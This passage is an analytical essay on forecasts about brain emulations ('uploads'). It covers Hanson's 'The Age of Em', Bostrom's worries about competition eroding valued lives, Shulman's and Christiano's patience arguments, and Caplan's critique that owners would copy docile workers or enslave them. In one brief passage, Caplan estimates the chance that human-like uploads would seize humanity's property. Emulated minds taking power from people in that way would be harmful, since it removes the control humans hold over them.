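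His other objection was that human motives are poorly adapted to present conditions, so their survival until now proves little. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Hanson had made a similar point about falling birth rates. Because humans reproduce slowly, their motives can stay poorly adapted for a long time, and copying would remove that delay.

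New territory could not keep up with the uploads either. If they colonised space in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they had reached would grow eightfold between year 100 and year 200, while a population that doubled every year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰.

But the mismatch cannot explain why people play at all, because our Pleistocene ancestors also danced and joked. Bostrom explained much of this behaviour as a costly signal, which is hard to fake because only a fit or well-connected individual can produce it. A peacock's extravagant tail is such a signal, since only a healthy bird can grow one. If advanced minds still need to impress one another, art and humour might survive as ways of doing so.

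Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt this. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds may have less wasteful ways to prove their quality. A bank would already rather see a customer's accounts than her Rolex, and an auditor might one day verify a mind's abilities by inspecting it directly. Third, some costly displays have no value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

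The point about mating is strong, although clans would still need to win over clients and allies. The point about auditors depends on someone being able to read a mind, and nobody can read an early upload. But a client could test a copy of Ann in a simulated office and learn more from that than from her jokes. Bostrom's third reason leaves the matter open, since a display might as easily be a song as a bonfire of blankets. Together, the three points give good reason not to count on signalling to preserve play, but they do not show that play would vanish.

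### Two ways to lose

Bostrom called minds that stay conscious and pursue activities worth doing for their own sake "eudaemonic agents". He pointed out that rivals could outcompete them in two senses. The eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking.

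Suppose two clans start out equally rich and both earn 45 percent a year, the growth rate in Hanson's 2001 model. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on concerts, holidays and children, so its wealth grows by 40.5 percent a year. After 20 years the second clan's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 35 percent, and after a century to 4 percent. Yet after 20 years it is about 900 times as rich as when it started.

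In 2002 Bostrom was unsure whether such an outcome would count as an existential disaster. In the 2004 essay he called it a disaster even if the eudaemonic agents kept everything they owned, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that nobody had yet claimed. But he also allowed that such rivals might do more good than harm if they enlarged the economy so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more.

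These positions are consistent if what matters is how much the eudaemonic agents have, rather than their share of the total. The clan that enjoys concerts loses something when its neighbour takes an unclaimed galaxy, but not when its neighbour merely gets richer faster.

Hanson had described a similar outcome in his 1990 newsgroup post "Down and Out in Nanoland", where rich people who declined to copy themselves lived in luxury while their share of the economy shrank. Whether that is a tragedy depends on what life is like for the growing majority. If they feel nothing, nearly all of the future's potential value is lost. If they are hard-working people who are glad to be alive, far less is lost, and Hanson would say that much has been gained.

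### Would the work be enjoyable?

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, where he credited Hanson with pioneering work on this kind of economy. He now argued that it hardly matters whether working uploads are slaves or free. A free worker on a subsistence wage spends it all on upkeep, and a slave's owner would pay for the same upkeep. If a law pushed wages higher, investors could copy workers who would willingly hand the surplus back.

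A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, objected that most people in history were poor but didn't live like slaves. This is a good objection, because a poor but free upload can at least leave a cruel employer. The commenter added that uploads need not suffer hunger, cold or sickness, and could have surroundings we would consider luxurious. Another replied that if caring about such things distracted uploads from work, they would lose out to uploads who ignored them.

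Bostrom expected many working lives to be very short. If uploads need sleep, an employer might find it cheaper to erase a tired worker in the evening and start a rested copy the next morning. The new copy remembers graduating at the top of her class, taking a holiday and hearing a rousing speech, and she is eager to begin. She is not much troubled that she will be erased that night, because employers would have chosen a template who felt that way. The method could suit a shop assistant, who may need to remember only the last twenty minutes, but not a novelist, who has to remember yesterday's chapter.

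In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from the same chapter, Bostrom (2014) asked whether these workers would enjoy themselves. He warned readers not to answer by imagining how they would feel in the workers' place. He gave little weight to surveys finding that most people are fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, because the owners of uploads could adjust the uploads' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. The owners would choose whichever mood produced the most work.

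Nobody knows which mood makes workers most productive. Bostrom suggested that cheerfulness may have evolved partly to advertise good health and good prospects. If so, humans may be more cheerful than efficient work requires, and workers anxiously fixated on avoiding mistakes might draft more contracts. He asked readers to imagine running at full speed on a steep treadmill, with the next break, which is also death, 49 years away. But he thought it equally possible that the best workers would be joyfully eager, in which case the upload economy "could be quite paradisiacal".

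For the first uploads, the evidence from human happiness deserves more weight than Bostrom gave it. In Hanson's scenario, engineers copy brains because they don't understand how brains work. Apart from trying simulated drugs, they could only choose among temperaments that some person already had. Many of the people who work long hours for little pay and keep volunteering for more presumably like the work. Evidence about present-day humans becomes much less useful once engineers can redesign moods.

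The reading group quoted Hanson's reply to people who find such futures repellent. He compared them to parents thinking of disowning a child, who should first study the child's life closely and ask which of their own values are fundamental and which are opinions they picked up. He noted that foragers had often despised the farmers who lived beside them. He did not claim that people who still rejected their descendants after such study would be wrong. His advice is sensible for judging hard-working uploads who take pride in different things from us, but it doesn't help us judge the mindless outsourcers, because they would have no point of view to study.

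### Work now, live later

Selection acts on what minds do, and a mind can put off what it enjoys. But both of Bostrom's scenarios assume a mind that values play will spend time and money on it while its rivals work.

Carl Shulman applied this idea to space in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations setting out to colonise an empty universe: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill it with happy people, and the Locusts, who only want to spread. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could send out probes almost as fast as the Locusts if they waited to create happy lives until there was nowhere left to reach.

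The delay puts the Eudaimonians at very little disadvantage. Each probe needs extra instructions for what to do at the end, but these are tiny compared with the other data it has to carry. If they slow the probe by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light year behind by the time the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light years. Over an unlimited distance, even this handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround them, but the race has to end because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach.

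Hanson agreed in the comments that patient competitors could end up controlling much of what was left, but he said it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone pointed out in reply that designers can program self-control into a probe. But nobody can program an early upload, so an upload economy would need people who already had that much self-control.

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano generalised the argument. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever the resources are eventually for. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will behave for a long time much like someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, so selection does not favour one over the other. Christiano argues that it does favour patient people over those who care mainly about the near future, because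 people who spend early leave less behind.

Evolution has produced plenty of selfishness, which seems to count against his view. He explained this in two ways. Animals do not plan far ahead, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them immediate drives. Parents also pass on their values unreliably, which limits how much selection can shape those values. Copying solves the second problem but not the first, because an upload plans no better than the person she came from.

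Christiano guessed that people's existing values about the distant future are mostly altruistic, so he expected altruism to gain influence. But he agreed with Bostrom that no law of nature makes productive minds happy, so someone would have to want happiness and have the means to bring it about. A future run by self-interested minds might consist of automation that experiences nothing, or of minds that crave survival and feel no joy.

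Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objected that fanatics care about the distant future too. He used the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to follow competing types:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *x*ᵢ is a group's share of the population, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and *f̄* is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows when the group spreads faster than average. In one of Crawford's examples, altruists with values like Christiano's start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else cares little about the long term and spreads at 1. The altruists' share climbs to just over 20 percent, then falls as the fanatics take over.

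Crawford invented these rates and conceded that no single fanatical group was likely to keep such a lead. But he is right that selection for patience does not favour good long-term goals over bad ones. The patience argument is still a partial answer to Bostrom, who feared that selection would work against good goals.

In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 blog post, Hanson wrote that people who put their present values ahead of reproduction must accept that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior". A clan can avoid this decline by postponing enjoyment, but the copies who work in the meantime lead the lives that Bostrom deplored. Ann's clan may be planning a magnificent retirement while a million copies of her draft contracts all day, but most of those copies will never see it.

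### Theft, drift and free riding

Bostrom considered whether a free market would let people invest now and enjoy the proceeds later. He gave three reasons to doubt it and concluded from them that only a single power at the top of the world order could protect eudaemonic agents. His reasons also apply to Shulman's and Christiano's patient minds.

The first is theft, since rivals might rob eudaemonic agents outright or get governments to pass unfair laws. Bostrom expected the more productive side to win. A patient clan is as productive as its rivals while it is saving, so it can afford equally good protection. It becomes vulnerable when it retires, because it then has a fortune but produces little, while its neighbours are still investing everything they have. A commenter on Shulman's post feared that colonists would have to spend all they had on defence. The reply was that stars are very far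 apart, and that colonists could at least use up their resources quickly on computation. Distance would not protect uploads who share a data centre.

Bostrom saw one way for some eudaemonic agents to become safe for good. If advanced minds could prove that their commitment to an alliance was permanent, these agents might join the winning side in a war. He thought this a destructive and risky way to reach peace.

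His second reason is that values drift. Error-correcting codes can keep a stored mind unchanged, but they do not protect its values once it starts living. Suppose that each subjective year, one in a thousand of the clan members who still care about the planned retirement stops caring, and none changes back. After 5,000 subjective years, fewer than 1 percent of the clan still wants it. At 260 times human speed, that takes about 19 calendar years.

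In a note, Bostrom suggested "safety pacts", in which an upload gives someone she trusts, perhaps an earlier copy of herself, the power to reverse changes she would not have approved of. A clan could store its founder for almost nothing and wake her to decide when the clan should stop saving. This looks like the best defence against drift, provided the working copies, who would control the money by then, still did as she asked.

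One of Christiano's readers doubted that a mind built to keep its values fixed could compete with less careful designs. Christiano answered that rivals who could not reason about the future would be weak in the long run. He acknowledged that he had not addressed the shorter term, when values might change in important ways, especially during a transition to machine intelligence.

The third reason is free riding. Suppose a million minds all want conscious, playful minds to exist in the distant future. Each sees that its own contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends its money on something else, and the playful minds disappear. The million minds would all have been happier with a compulsory fund. Patience doesn't solve this, because patient people can free ride too.

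How serious the problem is depends on what the patient minds want. If Ann only wants playful minds to survive somewhere, she can let others pay for them. If she thinks, as Christiano does, that twice as many happy people would be twice as good, every happy life she pays for is worth having whatever anyone else does. The same is true of her own retirement, if she wants to enjoy it.

Such minds still have to decide when to stop competing. Shulman's colonists can stop when they have claimed the last reachable galaxy. In an economy, that point comes only when nothing worth investing in is left, and until then Bostrom expected the biggest savers to behave like "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge". A clan that retires earlier leaves whatever is still unclaimed to the others, so each clan has a reason to wait for another to retire first.

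## How did The Age of Em change the forecast?

When Hanson returned to uploads in 2008, he focused on the first years of an upload economy instead of the distant future. In 1994 he had expected the winners to be capable people who would accept the hardest life for the lowest pay. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expected them to be the most productive people available, and he estimated how many there would be, how long they would work and how fast their economy would grow.

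### From pliable minds to productive ones

In *The economics of brain emulations* (2009), a short paper dating from 2008, Hanson complained that technologists may foresee a machine in some detail but mostly use "amateur intuitions" to predict its effects on society. He meant to supply the missing social science.

His article *Economics Of The Singularity* also came out in 2008, in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In this version, scanning a brain is expensive, so investors choose the few people most likely to be "flexible, cooperative, and productive" while leading a short, hard and childless life. Later investors copy whichever minds have the best record. Hanson wrote that if docile minds turned out to be the most productive, the economy might consist mainly of trillions of copies of each of a few very docile people. In 2000 he had given the Extropians a different reason, that the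 meek might inherit the earth because buyers would feel easier about them. He pointed out on Overcoming Bias that the magazine's opening paragraph was bolder than he had intended, with "I expect" where his last draft had "may".

By 2012 Hanson's forecast emphasised ability even more. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at that year's Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) described firms picking the smartest, most conscientious and best-adapted workers from seven billion people, until copies of a few hundred made up most of society. In *The Age of Em* the few hundred became about a thousand, whom Hanson compared to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. The revised edition of 2018 added four sections and many citations. In *What If Cheap Emulations*, Hanson (2023) still predicted that most uploads would be copies of the most productive humans.

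Low wages are a good reason for this change. In the earlier example of the lawyers, each copy costs $10,000 a year to run and Ann asks for another $5,000. A rival who asked for nothing beyond her upkeep could undercut Ann by only a third. Now suppose a third lawyer, Carol, wants $10,000 above her running costs but drafts contracts three times as fast as Ann. She does a year of Ann's work for about $6,700, which is less than the running costs of anyone working at Ann's speed. Once pay is close to running costs, employers gain little from finding people who will accept less, so they look for more productive people.

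### How the method works

Hanson assumes that uploads are cheap, then asks what the standard findings of physics, economics, sociology and other fields imply about a world with uploads. When a question gets hard, he moves on to the next. In a talk about the book, he compared this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, which he said theorists everywhere do.

To simplify the analysis, Hanson assumes that an upload's owner can start, stop, copy or erase it, or change its speed, but that nobody can edit it beyond a limited set of adjustments. He also assumes that markets have many buyers and sellers and little regulation, and that the shock of the transition has passed, so people have settled into more predictable habits. As he had told Hughes in 2006, light regulation was a starting point for analysis and not a recommendation. In the talk he said he was describing what would happen if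 people "did the least to avoid it".

The book contains hundreds of predictions made in this way, which Hanson calls "educated and often weak guesses". If he made 20 independent guesses, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, about 16 would come true, but the chance of all 20 coming true is about 1 percent. So the scenario as a whole is very unlikely, as Hanson would probably agree, but many of its parts could still be right. Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that even granting the technology, the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". That objection matters more for some predictions than others, because some have much more support.

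### Where the numbers come from

Hanson's estimate of wages depends on how many different workers compete. He expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time investors have scanned 1,000 people and engineers have found 1,000 useful "tweaks", which are small adjustments that improve a mind without redesigning it. If every tweak could be tried on every person, employers would have a million kinds of worker to choose from. Even a brilliant lawyer usually couldn't charge a high premium, because another candidate would be nearly as good.

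If wages can be up to four times running costs, an upload who costs $10,000 to run could earn as much as $40,000, which is more than Ann wants and less than Beth's $50,000. At that wage, she could spend three quarters of her pay on something other than staying alive. Hanson calls such wages "near subsistence", but in 1994 he expected competition to remove every comfort that didn't pay for itself.

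The thousand clans that earn most of the wages represent about one in seven million people in the world. If a single trait with a bell-shaped distribution decided who won, the winners would be about five standard deviations above average, further than almost anyone ever measured. But if five unrelated traits counted equally, a typical winner would need to be only about 2.3 standard deviations above average in each, which is unusual but not extreme, since about one person in 90 reaches that level.

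The first winners might be less impressive, because Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, which would limit investors to volunteers. If one person in a thousand agreed, investors would have seven million candidates, and the best thousand would be the top one in 7,000. He expects later scans to favour young people, who learn more easily. The figure of a thousand winners is a round number, and he briefly considers what would change if many more clans could compete.

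Hanson has two grounds for expecting the economy to double every few weeks. One is the time that factories today would need to produce their own mass in new goods. The other is history. By his figures in IEEE Spectrum, the forager economy doubled every 250,000 years or so, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 60-fold. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (The article gives a week to a month, which is faster than its own ratios allow.)

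Two past jumps are weak evidence for a forecast. Hanson calls the resulting predictions "clearly fantastic" and says they rest on a few poorly understood data points. Hanson's 2001 growth model, with deliberately cautious settings, gave a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, the economy would take 15 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with about ten months if it doubled monthly. Both rates would be extraordinary, but the slower one would give governments and displaced workers far longer to react.

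The typical upload runs about a thousand times faster than a human. This speed is a compromise, because a slower upload's job would change before her career was over, and a faster one would notice delays when talking to anyone far away. People take about a tenth of a second to react, so an upload at this speed takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so two such uploads can hold a natural conversation if they are within 15 kilometres of each other. If the economy doubles every month, they experience about 83 years between doublings. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which they would experience as one or two thousand years.

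Most uploads are also subjectively old. People today do their best work at about 40 to 50, and the introductory chapters of *The Age of Em* put the peak for uploads between 50 and a few centuries. Employers can copy a worker at the age when she works best, so nearly all workers can be at their peak at once. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, as old software does, until younger copies with newer training replace them.

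### What productive people are like

Hanson inferred the winners' personalities from evidence about people who do well at work today. These people tend to be smart, conscientious, gritty, agreeable, extraverted and calm. They are also more likely to be married, to be religious and to rise early. He expects uploads to share these traits, though in his talk he called such inferences "weak predictions".

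Part of this argument needs only correlation, because an investor who picks the most productive lawyers will also get whatever traits go with productivity, whether or not those traits cause it. Strong selection can also turn a weak correlation into a large difference. Suppose religiousness has a correlation of only 0.2 with productivity. If the relationship is linear, people five standard deviations above average in productivity will on average be one standard deviation above average in religiousness, which puts them ahead of about 84 percent of the population. But an ordinary survey includes nobody that productive, so we can't learn from one whether the relationship stays linear at that extreme.

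It is less clear that the correlations would survive in an upload economy. Early risers may do well now because offices open in the morning, but an upload's employer could start a rested copy at any hour. Marriage may help people at work partly because spouses share housework and childcare, but uploads would not need to cook or clean and would rarely have children. The correlation with conscientiousness is more likely to survive, since there seems to be no trade in which careless work is worth more.

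Another weakness of the comparison with billionaires and heads of state is that their success came partly from luck, family and a talent for self-promotion, as well as good work. A client choosing between uploads could give every candidate the same contract to draft and compare the results. Selection among uploads might therefore reward output more accurately than careers do now, and the winners might resemble today's successful people less than Hanson supposes.

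### Would they be workaholics?

Hanson expects uploads to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day and to "love their jobs". When an audience member asked how such long hours fit with a pleasant life, he answered that the most productive people today tend to be workaholics who are "really into their jobs".

In the 2010s he looked for better evidence about such lives. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had found little academic research on people who work 80 hours a week, and asked readers who had done so for a year or more what they had given up. As a substitute, he compared weekdays with weekends in a 2010 survey of how Americans spend their time. On weekdays people slept about 10 percent less, spent about half as much time socialising and cut religious activities by roughly 70 percent.

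The comparison is a poor guide to uploads. It covers everyone aged 15 and over, including people without jobs, and they average only about four hours of work on a weekday. They can also put off seeing friends until Saturday, while someone who works 80 hours every week may not be able to. Hanson expects hard-working uploads to be more religious, yet religion is among the things people cut most on weekdays. That may only be because many people worship on Sundays. One reader who replied was about to stop "that nonsense" after putting herself in the 80-hour category, counting the care of her small daughter as work.

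Pay also affects how long people work. Life & Letters (2014), a University of Texas magazine, reported that very long hours had grown disproportionately among very high earners, and attributed this to the sharp rise in their pay. Uploads wouldn't earn such high pay. They would have a harsher incentive, since an upload who can't pay for her hardware stops running, but people who work long hours for a fortune might not do the same just to cover their running costs. Investors would have to find people who would work hard without high pay.

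Even willing people get tired. AEI's *When Human Fatigue Becomes AI's Weakest Link* (2025) cites a 2014 study in which the economist John Pencavel found that output per hour falls steeply after about 50 hours a week, and that hours beyond 55 or 60 reduce total output. Working twelve hours a day adds up to 60 hours over five days, which is at the edge of what Pencavel's results would support, and 84 over seven. At 84 hours, by Hanson's own reasoning, competition should give uploads some of that time off. The winning uploads might tire more slowly than most people, but nobody has shown that they would.

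"Workaholic" can also describe people with different motives. The organisational psychologist Malissa Clark warns at the start of *Advice for the Workaholic in Your Life* that workaholism is more than long hours. A person may work late because she enjoys it, because she feels guilty when she stops, or because her boss expects it. An employer who sees only the finished contracts has no direct reason to prefer the worker who enjoys it. Hanson's evidence gives some support to the prediction that uploads will work hard, but less to the prediction that they will love working.

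### Spurs

In the 1994 article, Hanson imagined uploads sending copies on risky ventures that would probably fail. By 2016 he expected uploads to routinely make "spurs", copies that are ended or retired after a short task. He predicted that spurs would do most of the work, that many of their tasks would take about an hour of subjective time, and that most uploads at any moment would be spurs.

Spurs are popular because they are cheap. A worker who puts in 8 to 12 hours a day needs two or three hours of paid hardware time for every hour she works, because the hardware also runs while she sleeps and relaxes. A spur, like the one-day workers Bostrom described, starts rested, does the job and stops. This fits Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. The disadvantage is that whatever a spur learns is lost.

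Hanson's favourite example is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Each morning he splits into a thousand copies, each copy does a two-hour job, and one of them goes home to enjoy the rest of the day. He remembers a life of leisure, but he and his copies spend about 99 percent of their hours working.

Spurs also let people use secret information to persuade someone without disclosing it. Suppose a president wants to convince a citizen that a war is justified but can't reveal the reasons. A copy of each goes into a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a safe. The president's copy explains everything, and the citizen's copy sends out a single yes or no. The citizen learns whether she would have been persuaded, and both copies end.

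All this requires uploads that accept ending. Hanson compares ending to being at a party that one won't remember, as he did in 1994. A spur could think that she is about to die, or that she will only forget what she did today. He predicts that uploads will take the second view. He claims only that this view helps them get along in a world that "selects for that sort of attitude", not that it is philosophically correct.

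Copies must still hold this attitude after the split. The plumber can easily agree in the morning, when he can look forward to the afternoon off. Two hours later, 999 copies who remember agreeing find that they are the ones who will stop. A candidate who changes her mind at that point is no use to an employer, whatever she believed beforehand. Employers could test for this, because Hanson expects uploads to agree to occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality. An employer could use one to see how a candidate's spurs behave near the end.

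Retirement would make the ending easier to accept, because a spur could go on living at a slower speed. The cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so a slow retirement costs very little, but retiring every spur would still be hard. Suppose Ann runs at a thousand times human speed and, like the plumber, makes 999 spurs on each of her subjective days. In one calendar year she lives through a thousand years, and about 365 million spurs finish their work. By the end of that year, running all of them at human speed would cost more than 4,000 times as much as the work itself. At a millionth of human speed it would cost less than half a percent as much as the work, excluding storage, but each retired spur would experience only about half a minute a year. That is hardly different from ending, since the era lasts only a year or two.

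### Back to the values of farmers

Hanson also expects uploads' culture to move closer to that of farming societies. He starts from international surveys, in which people in poor countries tend to put more weight on conformity, security, religion, marriage, hard work and trust in authority, and people in rich countries on individual choice, tolerance, pleasure and leisure. He thinks hunter-gatherers had values more like those of people in rich countries, and subsistence farmers more like those of people in poor countries.

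Hanson's explanation is that humans evolved to find the forager's life natural. Farming required people to stay in one place, do tedious work and accept inequality, and strong social pressures, including religion, pushed them into it. Those pressures worked because people feared what would happen if they resisted. As industry made people richer, they had less to fear, so they drifted back towards what felt natural. Uploads would be poor again and have to live in ways a forager would find strange, so Hanson expects the drift to reverse. They would value honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work more than rich people do now, and care less about travel, leisure and variety. He expects their attitudes to sex, however, to stay closer to those of foragers.

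This is part of a larger claim about the present, which Hanson calls a "dreamtime". Wealth now protects people from the consequences of behaviour that leaves them with fewer descendants, and his main example is low birth rates in rich countries. He also points to spending that he thinks is partly for showing off, such as medicine in the United States, which rose from 4 percent of national income in 1930 to 18 percent today. He expects competition to end the dreamtime eventually, and uploads would be an early step.

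In Hanson's 1994 paper, the population's values changed because some minds made more copies than others. The farmer argument in The Age of Em is different because the same mind might become more conservative when it is poor. Both could happen, but the winning clans would probably begin with people from rich countries, and copies would start with those people's values. For the farmer argument to hold, they would have to become more traditional after uploading, or investors would have to prefer people who were already traditional.

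It is also unclear what would frighten an upload into farmer-style attitudes. Farmers feared famine, disease and invasion. Hanson's uploads don't go hungry or fall ill, and they care little when a single copy ends. They would still have reason to fear unemployment, war and the theft of their minds, and perhaps that would be enough. But the surveys compare countries where poverty usually means physical hardship, so they can't separate the effect of low income from the effect of danger. In the book's opening chapters, Hanson says only that uploads "may have" more conservative values, which is about as much as his evidence supports. He was more confident in his talk about the book, where he predicted a resurgence of religion among uploads and of farmer-style attitudes in general.

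### Poor but comfortable

The absence of hardship is one of the better-supported parts of the forecast. Hanson says that uploads on subsistence wages need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or dirt. The expensive part of an upload's life is running her brain, and a beautiful virtual house adds very little to that. Even a poor upload can have a banquet every night, though she can't afford the time to enjoy it.

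Hanson expects uploads to have spectacular virtual surroundings but few intelligent characters in them apart from one another, because scenery is cheaper to simulate than minds. A virtual waiter who can hold a real conversation needs a mind of his own, and someone has to pay to run it. Hanson thinks whole teams would be copied at once, partly so that friends and lovers could stay together until the team ended or retired.

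"Need not suffer" is a weaker claim than "will not suffer". Hanson also expects competition to bring more punishment at work, and he thinks a stolen mind could be tortured. He suggests that uploads who become depressed or lovesick might go back to a version saved before the trouble started. Restoring that version spares the next copy, but the unhappy one has already suffered, and the clan does not remember her unhappiness.

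If a researcher stopped the plumber's copies at random and asked about their lives, nearly all would be at work but would remember mostly leisure. Hanson's claim that to most uploads "it seems good to be an em" relies partly on such memories. In his talk he admitted that the plumber was "misremembering", but added that the plumber would know the truth if asked and would probably enjoy the work too. Hanson also argues that productive people tend to be happier, but many of those people are well paid as well as admired, and uploads would be admired without being well paid.

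### The two forecasts compared

| | 1994 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favours | Capable people who accept the lowest pay and value life even when it is hard | The most productive people, who work long hours and accept the ending of spurs |
| Size of the pool | Whoever uploads early; the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job | About 1,000 scans bring wages down; the 1,000 best clans out of some seven billion people earn most wages |
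| Speed | "Very fast indeed", with no date or rate | The economy doubles every few weeks, and the era lasts a year or two |
| Distance from present humans | The most extreme values of the first uploads, then further change | An elite near the range of human variation, with values closer to farmers' |

The last row may be the most surprising, since a wider search for talent and faster growth might be expected to make uploads less like ordinary people. In the 1994 version, selection first sorted the available minds, then acted on changes that appeared as the copies aged and adapted. Hanson thought then that uploads might keep learning for hundreds or even thousands of subjective years. By 2016 he expected them to become uncompetitive within a few centuries and be replaced by younger copies. Like restarting Ann from a backup, this replacement discards most of the older copies' changes.

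Tweaks to the copied minds could still change the population in new ways, since employers would keep the tweaks that raised output. Hanson thinks the brain is so complex that tweaks are unlikely to remove any major human ability altogether. He thinks they would more likely weaken some inclinations, such as those toward art, sex and parenting.

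## Would the most copied minds still be recognisably human?

Hanson expected uploads to keep a human character for two reasons. Investors would choose them from existing people, so no new upload could be stranger than the strangest person scanned. Engineers would also understand brains too poorly to reorganise them. In a review of *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey noted that Hanson expected tweaks to double an upload's IQ at most before they stopped helping much. The book's website described an upload as "a robot brain, but recognizably human".

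Two critics disagreed with Hanson in 2016. Bryan Caplan argued that some people are very docile, and that owners would copy only them. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought that people would learn to alter uploaded minds almost as soon as the first ones existed.

### Caplan's robot-like workers

Much of *The Age of Em* argues by analogy that uploads should behave as people usually do in similar situations, because they are copies of people. In his June 2016 review, Caplan pointed out that Hanson also expects investors to copy a tiny, hand-picked group. He asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. In a summary a few days later, Caplan (2016) wrote that if they did, it would be "silly" to discuss the love lives and religion of uploads.

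In July, Caplan set out the argument in five steps, starting with the claim that sympathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another. He expected most people to feel little sympathy for software, so neither they nor their courts would regard uploads as human. He later guessed that people would treat uploads worse than they treat other mammals, and he compared uploads to characters in a video game.

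Humans would also decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. If neither law nor moral feeling stopped them, they could enslave the copies. Caplan thought an owner's only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is that he doesn't know how much they can do. Copying would let him find out. He could make a few dozen copies of Ann, the contract lawyer, threaten them with death and count the contracts they draft. He could then demand as much from every other copy and inflict terrible pain on any that fell short.

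Caplan saw little reason to expect any of this to change. Treating uploads kindly would cost more as their numbers grew, and workers whom owners had chosen for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

Caplan doesn't believe that uploads would be conscious, so he called this a great outcome, with humans rich and safe. Someone who thinks uploads could suffer might accept every step of the argument and still call the outcome a catastrophe.

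He also thought human-like uploads would be dangerous. He calculated that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over one calendar year would be around 40 percent, which implies about 100 generations a year. An owner who believed this would want docile workers even if they produced somewhat less.

Caplan (2016) wrote that Hanson's "entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated", and that at least 90 percent of the details would be wrong if owners chose robot-like people. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. After checking them, Caplan lowered his estimate to "only 80% wrong". He thought, for example, that uploads would never make excuses, and that they would belong to their owners' teams and so would not form clans.

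When Hanson redid the count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he set aside four of Caplan's 23 comments and found that Caplan disputed 12 of the remaining 19 claims, or 63 percent. Six of those disputes arose because Caplan thought uploads would be robot-like, two arose because he thought they would own nothing, and only four were about anything else, such as the size of cities. Five pages are too few to judge a book, but most of this disagreement clearly comes from Caplan's view of who would be copied and who would own them.

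### Would owners want slaves?

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect others to treat their uploads decently or be killed against their will. He expected the volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. This is a good answer for the first scans, since a successful lawyer is unlikely to give up her life if she expects her copies to be tortured.

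But her consent cannot protect copies that other people control. Hanson admitted that if slavery were legal, copies of a single productive upload could fill every job that slaves did. So he thought the main question was whether slavery would be an efficient way to get work done.

Caplan had told him to read the economics of slavery. After a quick review of it, Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, treated control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which people have divided in four main ways:

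- Under full control, the owner holds all three rights and uses the threat of pain to force people to do work they hate, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton.
- Under mixed control, the worker decides many details of the job and keeps some income or status. This was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs.
- Under debt, the worker owes money but mostly chooses her own job and home.
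- Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or her associates, often in return for a debt.

Hanson expected full control to work badly in most upload jobs because they would be complex, though he allowed that it might be more efficient in a few. He saw no great advantage in owning workers under the milder arrangements, because slavery hurts motivation and "debt should be good enough".

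American slaveholders treated skilled workers differently from field workers. According to the blog Slavery Remembrance Day (2019), enslaved carpenters and masons could often choose their own employers, and some lived apart from their masters. The blog also reports Fenoaltea's 1981 objection to historians who credited the productivity of slave farms to rewards. If slaves in the fields produced more than free workers, rewards could not be the reason, since free workers were paid too. Both points support Hanson's view that owners relied on force to drive field workers and used rewards to motivate skilled ones.

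Hanson found no data on how much buyers valued docility, but he found that slaves in the American South sold for more if they had artisan skills, or if the seller guaranteed that they were not sick and would not run away. That premium for a guarantee suggests that buyers paid for some kinds of obedience. Slaves whose owners chose to sell them sold for less than those whose owners were forced to sell, presumably because buyers suspected hidden faults. Caplan could reply that testing a few copies would remove that suspicion.

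The historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, had no idea what an "Em" was but found several mistakes in the history:

| Hanson's statement | Hansen's correction |
|---|---|
| Slaves were about 10 percent of the population of the US South | The share ranged from about 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina |
| White men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies | Nobody knows, but as many as 10 percent of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white |
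| Indentured servitude was a temporary form of slavery | No historian he knew of treats the two as equivalent |
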